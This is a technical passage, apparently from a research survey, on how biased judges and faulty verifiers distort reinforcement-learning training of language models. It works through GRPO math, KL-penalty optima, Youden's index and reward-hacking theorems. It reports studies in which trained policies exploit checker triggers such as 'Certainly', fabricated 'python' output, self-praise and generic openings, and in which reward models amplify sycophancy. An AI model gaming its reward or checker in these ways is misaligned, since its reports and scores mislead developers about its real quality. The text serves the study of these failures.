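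Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed one, called Dr. GRPO, to address a problem other than judge bias: with right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a group of eight that splits seven to one. If one response in eight has a summary, then with the division its advantage is about +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Without it, a one-point bonus gives advantages of +0.875 and −0.125.

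Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. That division spreads the penalty for a bad response over all its words, so a long bad response is penalized less per word than a short one. Training can therefore lengthen bad responses even when the judge has no preference for length, so growth in response length doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is the cause.

With a right-or-wrong checker, eight answers that are all right or all wrong get the same reward, so the update is zero. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for a collection of 215,608 maths problems. But a judge that gives graded scores will rarely give all eight answers the same score. If the answers are equally good, the differences between their scores are all bias or noise, and the update still acts on them.

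*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) shows that real reward models score equally good responses differently. In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles that year, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

They also tested Skywork V1 on a benchmark of prompts that have several good answers. When one response was better, it scored that response clearly higher in 99% of pairs. But when two responses were equally good, it gave them nearly equal scores (a gap of at most a tenth of the spread for that prompt) in only 42% of pairs. Common benchmarks for reward models mostly measure whether a model scores better responses higher, so a model can do very well on them and still have a large within-prompt spread of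 bias.

### Between-system and within-prompt spread

A judge's bias can have a large between-system spread, a large within-prompt spread, both or neither.

| | Small within-prompt spread | Large within-prompt spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Small between-system spread** | The judge marks every response two points too high. Neither the ranking nor training is affected. | The judge rewards closing summaries, and every system writes them about half the time. The ranking is correct, but training produces more summaries. |
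| **Large between-system spread** | The judge rewards headings. One system always uses them and the others never do. The ranking can be wrong, but training any one of these systems has almost no headings bias to act on. | The judge rewards length. Some systems write more than others, and each system's own responses vary in length. Both the ranking and training are affected. |

Self-preference could also have a within-prompt spread, so it may not belong in the lower left cell, even though a model's style is much the same in all its responses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions one explanation for self-preference, which is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Some of a policy's responses to a prompt will be more predictable to the judge than others.

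Xu and colleagues mainly study a different bias. Grading instructions often list the possible scores with a description of each, and judges tend to favour scores in certain positions in the list, some the first and others the last. Because the instructions are the same for every system, we might expect this bias to have little effect on comparisons.

Six judges scored four candidate responses to each prompt in three datasets. Each judge scored every response ten times with the possible scores listed in the usual order, and ten times with the order varied so that every score appeared equally often in every place. Compared with the usual order, averaging over the varied orders changed which response scored highest on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no overall preference for any place in the list, but its highest-scoring response still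 changed on 21 to 38% of prompts.

It's hard to say how much of this would carry over to training, because the four candidates came from four different models rather than one policy, and Xu and colleagues didn't train a model on the scores. Ties probably also explain some of the changes. A judge that reads a response ten times in the same way will usually return the same whole number from 1 to 5, so several candidates can share the top score until the varied orders separate them. But responses from a single policy are probably closer in quality than responses from four models, which would make their ranking even easier to change.

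### The optimum under a KL penalty

A single update changes a policy only slightly. To predict the effect of many updates, we need to know which policy the judge would score highest, and that depends on how far training lets the policy move from its starting point.

Developers often limit this movement with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, then for a given prompt

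KL(π, π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y written by π

This is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if π often writes responses that π₀ would rarely have written. Training then maximises

average S − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(S/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.25, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of exp(4), or about 55.

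Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a proof of this known result. A short version starts by rearranging the formula to get S = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity that training maximises turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

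A constant bias cancels here too. Adding c to every score multiplies both exp(S/β) and Z by exp(c/β), so their ratio stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this in general form, treating two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

These formulas apply when the score is not divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it acts roughly like using a smaller β on prompts where the scores are close together, so small differences in bias have a larger effect.

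We can now work out how fast the average bias grows as the penalty gets weaker. Let t = 1/β. For any property f of a response, the optimal policy's average is

E[f] = Σ f π₀ exp(tS) / Σ π₀ exp(tS)

Differentiating with respect to t gives E[fS] − E[f]E[S], which is the covariance of f and S. The noise averages out, so we can put S = q + b. Taking f first as the bias and then as the quality gives

- rate of change of average bias = Var(b) + Cov(b, q)
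- rate of change of average quality = Var(q) + Cov(b, q)

The variances and the covariance are taken over one policy's responses to one prompt. The average bias doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so we can't use the c and dᵢ that decide a ranking to predict how fast the bias will grow in training. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe when a score keeps rising while true value stalls or falls. In our notation, quality falls when Cov(b, q) is negative and larger in magnitude than Var(q).

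A difference in quality can also offset the judge's average bias. If responses with summaries are 1.5 points worse than those without, a one-point bonus still leaves them half a point behind, so training makes summaries rarer. The effect on training depends on whether responses with the biased feature score higher overall, including any difference in quality.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested a prediction of this kind in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

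They then sampled several ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy became more common on questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. They were selecting among a fixed model's responses rather than training it, but their theory predicts that training would shift sycophancy in the same direction. The direction could reverse under strong optimisation if a few responses of one kind have extremely high scores.

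### The summary example under training

System X from the earlier example has a quality of 7.0 and a summary rate of 48%, so with a one-point bonus for each summary it scores 7.48. An untrained system V has a quality of 7.3 and a summary rate of 50%, so it scores 7.80. The judge correctly ranks V above X.

Suppose X's developer now trains it on this judge's scores. To isolate the effect of the bias, we assume that all of X's responses to a prompt are equally good. We also assume that X starts with a 48% chance of writing a summary on every prompt. The odds of a summary are then 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, and training to the optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β).

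| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Summary rate of X | Score of X | Score of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 48% | 7.48 | 7.80 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 72% | 7.72 | 7.80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 87% | 7.87 | 7.80 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 98% | 7.98 | 7.80 |

With β = 0.25, X scores half a point more than before, although its responses are no better. It now outscores V, which is still 0.3 points better in quality. X outscores V for any β below about 0.68.

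Before training, the differential parts of the bias were −0.01 for X and +0.01 for V. They are now +0.24 and −0.24, so V's advantage in quality is smaller than the difference in bias, and the condition for a correct order no longer holds. Training has turned a common-mode bias into a differential one without changing the judge.

The effect slows as the summary rate approaches 100%. At a rate of 98%, every response has a summary in about 85% of groups of eight. The bonus is constant within those groups and cancels, so they put no pressure on the policy to write summaries more or less often.

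The effect of training depends on how the 48% arises. Suppose X always wrote summaries on 48% of the prompts and never on the rest. Its leaderboard score would be the same, but no group would contain both kinds of response, so training would leave the summary rate at 48%. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from a leaderboard that reports only average scores.

β is measured in the same units as the score, so whether the values in the table are typical depends on the score's scale. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, but with scores divided by their standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* dropped the penalty, on the grounds that its rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. If a developer dropped the penalty with a biased judge, the optimal policy in this example would add a summary to every response. The table shows the optimum under each penalty, and training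 may stop well before reaching it.

### When quality improves too

Responses do differ in quality, and training on a biased judge often still makes the policy better. Suppose that half of X's responses to each prompt have a quality of 7.5 and half have 6.5, whether or not they end with a summary. The average is still 7.0.

If bias and quality are independent like this, exp(S/β) is exp(q/β) times exp(b/β). The first factor makes good responses more common and the second makes summaries more common. Neither affects the other, so for a given β, the policy gains exactly as much quality as it would from an unbiased judge. But it also moves further from where it started, as the table shows.

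| Judge | β | Quality | Summary rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.25 | 7.48 | 48% | 0.60 |
| Biased, same β | 0.25 | 7.48 | 98% | 1.24 |
| Biased, same KL divergence | 0.54 | 7.36 | 85% | 0.60 |

If a developer limits the KL divergence itself, for example by stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance, quality rises by 0.36 instead of 0.48 (last row), because about half of the allowed movement goes into writing summaries. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives an identity in which the KL divergence grows with 1/β in proportion to the variance of the whole score, so variance in the bias uses up the allowed KL divergence just as variance in quality does. If quality and bias are both normally distributed with equal variance, the policy gains about 71% of the quality it could have gained from an unbiased judge.

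The judge's score also exaggerates the improvement. With β = 0.25, X's score rises by 0.98 while its quality rises by 0.48, so about half of the score increase comes from bias.

Assuming independence is also optimistic. Suppose that quality varies only with the presence of a summary, and that responses with summaries are 0.4 points worse, perhaps because the summary leaves less room for the answer. The judge still scores them 0.6 points higher. With β = 0.25, the summary rate rises to 91%. X's average quality falls by 0.17 points, while its average judge score rises by 0.26.

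Viswanathan and colleagues saw quality fall in a training experiment with a deliberately mixed reward. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses to tasks with checkable instructions. In 80% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the two were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

A policy trained on this reward model first got better at following instructions, then got worse while its hedging increased. At one point it answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". When only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging, instruction-following still declined, but much less. So a biased feature can do harm even when the reward model's training data is mostly about quality, although these experiments used only one base model.

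### Reward variance and the speed of training

Training can improve quality only if the judge's scores vary with quality among responses to the same prompt. A judge whose scores vary little within a prompt may therefore let less bias into training, but it may also improve quality less. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary among one policy's responses to a prompt.

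"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that training is slow if the reward model's scores vary little across the policy's responses to a prompt, however accurately it ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. Training slows because changing the policy gains little reward when all its likely responses score about the same. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt should weaken the effect, since it enlarges small differences.

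In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an update without that division. A strong reward model stood in for human judgment and defined the true reward. They compared five reward models trained on its preferences with a sixth that ordered all responses perfectly but gave them very similar scores. They put all the scores on a common scale.

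The sixth model was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, while the others' ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the other five, which ordered only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of these five worked better than training directly on the true reward.

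Across the reward models, the rise in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the perfectly accurate model with low variance was included, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. When they trained for longer on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

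Reward variance also depends on the policy, because it only counts responses that the policy is likely to write. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't show which one will train a particular policy best.

For a biased judge, high variance is not necessarily good news. Leaving out noise, the variance of the score is

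Var(S) = Var(q) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(b, q)

so a judge can have a high variance because it separates good responses from bad ones, or because it strongly rewards summaries. Viswanathan and colleagues make this point in reply to Razin and colleagues. They argue that variance between responses of different quality helps training, while variance between equally good responses harms it.

In the second experiment by Razin and colleagues, for example, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four public reward models for every policy, and training raised the score it gave the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not show a matching gain.

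## Errors a policy can trigger and errors it cannot

Many training runs use a pass/fail reward instead of a graded score. A checker compares the final answer with a key, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. It can pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). Some checkers with very high error rates still train good models, while others with low error rates ruin them. The difference is mostly whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

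### Random errors and Youden's index

Suppose that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, FPR, and every right answer has the same chance of failing, FNR. Let q be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response's average score is then

average S = FPR + J × q, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

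The group baseline removes the FPR term, as in the earlier example with error rates of 20% and 10%, and J scales down what remains. That checker also ranks systems correctly on a leaderboard, giving scores of 0.76 and 0.69 to two systems that are right 80% and 70% of the time. The bias depends only on whether the answer is right, so as long as J is positive, a policy can raise its average score only by being right more often.

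*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how GRPO behaves with such a checker. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Accuracy therefore rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. For any positive J, the paper's model predicts that accuracy will reach the same final level as with a perfect checker, but will take longer to get there.

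In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped unit test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. They ran each setting five times.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
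| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisy runs had not caught up by then, so the experiment can't confirm that they would reach the same final accuracy.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the division by σ may explain part of this. On a problem that the policy solves one time in eight, the checker with 70% false negatives passes about 4% of responses, and the one with 70% false positives passes about 74%. σ is then about 0.19 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so the gap in advantage is more than twice as large with false negatives. The theory predicts faster progress late in training without false negatives, so they could become the more harmful error in a longer run.

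Errors that affect a whole group at once seem to do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with probability p, inverted every test result in a group. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is again J. Inverting 20% of groups lowered validation reward by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty intervals allow for larger losses. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

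At an error rate of 10%, flipping the results of individual responses gave a best validation reward of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups. Both methods have the same J, but individual flips can reorder the responses within a group, whereas flipping a whole group either preserves the order or reverses it. Only two runs used individual flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

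### Exceptions to slower learning

With a KL penalty, random errors reduce final accuracy as well as training speed. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). With β = 0.25 and J = 0.7, a policy that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 94% instead of 98%, however long it trains.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi lists other exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. Another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

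The policy could not exploit any of these flips. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model that predicted the test results, the reward from that model kept rising while the true validation reward fell. This was a single run, but random errors with a positive J shouldn't produce that pattern.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones. An error is systematic if it depends on something about the question or response other than whether the answer is right. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors changes as the policy learns to produce or avoid whatever causes them.

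The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check every answer exactly, so the true accuracy is always known. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% after training with a perfect checker. They then added one kind of error at a time to the checker and trained each model for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each question. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

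| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Half of right answers fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Right answers fail if they use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Wrong answers pass if within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
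| Any response containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Any response containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Systematic false negatives usually caused only a delay because the policy could stop triggering them. It learned to write its answers without the bracket, and the checker then marked them correctly. Accuracy rose more slowly than with a perfect checker but ended close to the same level, although OLMo was still well short of it when the checker rejected half its right answers.

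In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops too early. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed with the 10% tolerance. Almost every response in a group then had the same score, so the update had few score differences to use.

A trigger that guarantees a pass hides differences in quality, because a pass is worth 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In the closing-summary example, by contrast, the bonus cancels once every response has a summary, so differences in quality still affect the update.

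In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. The difference between "Certainly" and "python" came from what the models wrote along with the word. Models that used "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Those that used "python" wrote what looked like a program and invented its output. They could not run the program, so the answers that passed were usually wrong.

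The same three outcomes appeared in repeat runs with different random seeds and with OLMo3-32B. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gave similar results.

### Which triggers do damage

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect checker would give the responses containing the trigger. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the policy's other responses to the same questions, and negative if less often.

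They measured this for three-word phrases in 9,216 responses written before training. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, using a checker that passed any response containing that phrase. The table shows four of the 51.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
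| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, because they spread along with correct working. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear as the policy learned to answer correctly without them, so "let me verify" did almost no damage.

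Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and accuracy loss across the four phrases doesn't follow the product. The products, from lowest to highest, are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033, and the final accuracies are 2%, 89%, 72% and 68% respectively, so it's better to treat the two factors separately.

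The initial error rate predicts the results of training even less well. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that passed answers close to the true value and removed its tolerance for errors on one side of that value. The new checker passed strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided tolerance to aim too high or too low.

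At the other extreme, a checker that failed every answer in English started with a false-negative rate close to 100%. Training still worked after a long delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it plateaued much lower than they did. A trigger can also be too hard to hit. When the checker automatically passed responses within a certain range of lengths, most runs were only delayed, because the models had trouble producing responses of those lengths.

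How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" made the checker pass a wrong answer only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers themselves, but language model judges have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept responses with a generic opening. The policy ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

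### When the score rises and accuracy falls

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the field's largest gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one, for a checker that never fails a right answer. Let a be the share of responses that pass and h the share of those passes that are wrong. Accuracy is then a × (1 − h), and at any moment in training it falls if

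a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of passes are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because more responses pass. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of wrong passes rises from 20% to 45%. The average score rises by 20 points, but accuracy drops from 48% to 44%.

They also derive when h increases. Let r be the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make right answers more likely. Let w and f be the corresponding directions for wrong answers that pass and for answers that fail. If training follows the exact gradient of the average score, h increases when

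(w − r) · (r − f) + h × |w − r|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour right answers over failing ones also favour wrong passes over right answers. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so wrong passes can help produce more wrong passes. But the first term can be negative and outweigh the second, and then the share of wrong passes shrinks.

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrong passes from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right.

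### A known bias in a language model judge

In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues used graded scores instead of passes and fails. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score when a response had a chosen feature, so better responses could still earn more.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise, or a strict output format. Qwen3.5-27B was both the ordinary judge and the feature detector.

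The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation to the step at which the biased score has diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature has become common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent onset step.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
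| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. It comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The policy generally took longer to exploit features that were more common in unsuccessful responses. This fits the earlier formula, in which a negative covariance between bias and quality slows the growth of the average bias. It also resembles the conditional advantage of Egashira and colleagues. However, six runs of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

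Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the format did not. It may have been hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for the format directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect on how fast the format spread after onset. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the size of a bonus matter less.

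The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or the bonus for the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover, and that it might have exploited them with longer training. A judge can therefore have a sizeable bias that does no visible harm in a particular training run.

Where the policy did exploit the bonus, it became worse at the task it was training for. The table gives results from two tests of the models trained on VerInstruct. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of responses.

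| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

All three biased runs scored at least six points lower on IFBench than the run with the ordinary judge. On Arena-Hard, only the format run scored lower. A leaderboard based on Arena-Hard would have ranked the self-praise run first, even though it did worst on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features as the biased judges.

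The medical models showed a similar loss. Training with the ordinary judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This time the Arena-Hard score also fell, from 10.6 to 8.5.

### Leaky unit tests

Some systematic false positives seem to do little damage, even when they are common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. With so few tests, many wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on a stricter set of about 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

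The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, where both groups were scored with the stricter tests, these models did only 0.20 points worse, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the small gap doesn't mean training failed for both.

Some of the extra reward went to correct programs, because some of the stricter tests were faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so more than 1,300 rewards went to wrong programs.

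The share of false passes didn't grow over the 400 steps. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the test with one of them was too weak to rule out a modest increase. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same score, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. The policy could have learned from those groups, but there was probably no general trick to learn. "Certainly" earns a pass on every question, whereas a missing test helps only on the problem that lacks it. For the problem with the most false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.

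An error can do harm even if the policy doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study whose answer keys contained wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Zhang also limits the result to short runs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might learn which cases the tests leave out and write programs that handle only the tested cases.

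## Why a correct ranking of existing models does not cover the policies training can reach

A leaderboard tests a finite list of models. Training can change a model's response probabilities by any small amount, so it moves through a continuous range of policies, almost none of which are on that list. A judge can rank every model on the list correctly and still prefer a worse policy one update away from one of them.

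### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this kind of disagreement exactly in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definitions apply to any two rewards and a given set of policies. Here the rewards are quality and the judge's score, and each policy has an average quality and an average score.

- The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π′ has the higher score and π has the higher quality.
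- They are unhackable if the set contains no such pair.
- They are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, including ties.
- A reward is trivial if every policy in the set gets the same average.

Two rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent, because one may score two policies equally while the other does not. If a judge ranks ten systems correctly, the judge's scores and the systems' quality are unhackable on those ten systems. Adding policies to the set can make an unhackable pair hackable, but never the reverse.

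### One prompt and three responses

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses. The good response has a quality of 1 and a judge score of 1, and the bad response has 0 for both. The third response also has a quality of 0, but it contains padding that raises its judge score to 2.

| Policy | Good | Bad | Padded | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
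| Second system | 70% | 18% | 12% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Third system | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Third system after a small change | 75% | 11% | 14% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Highest-scoring policy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 2 |

The bias averages 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18 points for the three systems, so almost all of it is shared, and the judge ranks them correctly. But shifting five percentage points of probability from the third system's good response to its padded one raises the system's score and lowers its quality. The policy with the highest possible score never gives a good response.

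The correct ranking gives little information about how the judge scores padding. In the next table, the three systems stay the same and the padded response's score varies.

| Score of the padded response | Ranking of the three systems | Can a change raise the score and lower quality? | Highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correct | no | always good |
| 0.5 | correct | yes | always good |
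| 2 | correct | yes | always padded |
| 4 | top two reversed | yes | always padded |

The ranking stays correct until a padded response scores about 3.3, more than three times the score of a good response. The threshold that matters for training is 1, because above it a padded response scores higher than a good one.

The second row shows how strict the definition of hackable is. If padded responses score 0.5, replacing all of the third system's bad responses and a few of its good ones with padded ones raises its score from 0.845 to 0.875 but lowers its quality from 0.80 to 0.75. The two rewards are therefore hackable, even though a policy that maximised the score would be perfect.

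*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition of hackability. It calls a score hackable if the score correlates with quality over the starting policy's behaviour, but a policy that maximises the score is worse than the starting policy. By that definition, a padded score of 2 is hackable but a padded score of 0.5 is safe.

### The theorem for continuous sets

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. A set is open if every policy in it can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set. For example, the policies that give every possible response some positive probability form an open set. A finite list of policies doesn't contain an open set, because it leaves out the policies between its members.

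With three possible responses, each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner is the policy that always gives one particular response. Average quality and average score are both linear in the response probabilities, so policies of equal quality lie on a straight line, and so do policies of equal score.

If the two lines through a point inside the triangle cross, they divide the area around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the score is higher and quality is lower than at the point. Every neighbourhood of the point, however small, includes part of that wedge. The wedge disappears only if the lines coincide and both rewards rise towards the same side. Because both rewards are linear, they then order every pair of policies the same way. With more responses, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, but the argument is the same.

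*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the disagreement by the angle between the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards order all policies alike. If it is θ degrees, a share θ/180 of the directions that raise the score also lower quality. In the example, the angle is 30 degrees when padding scores 0.5, so one in six of these directions lowers quality. When padding scores 2, the angle is 90 degrees and half of them lower quality.

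For a policy that gives one response to each prompt, equivalence on all policies requires

average S = a × q + h(prompt)

with the same positive number a for every prompt. This allows the constant and prompt-only biases that cancel in training, as well as random checker errors with a positive Youden's index. Any other bias is hackable.

A judge that ranks individual responses correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three responses have qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and the judge scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has an average quality and an average score of 1.2. Always giving the middle response lowers the average quality to 1 but raises the average score to 1.5.

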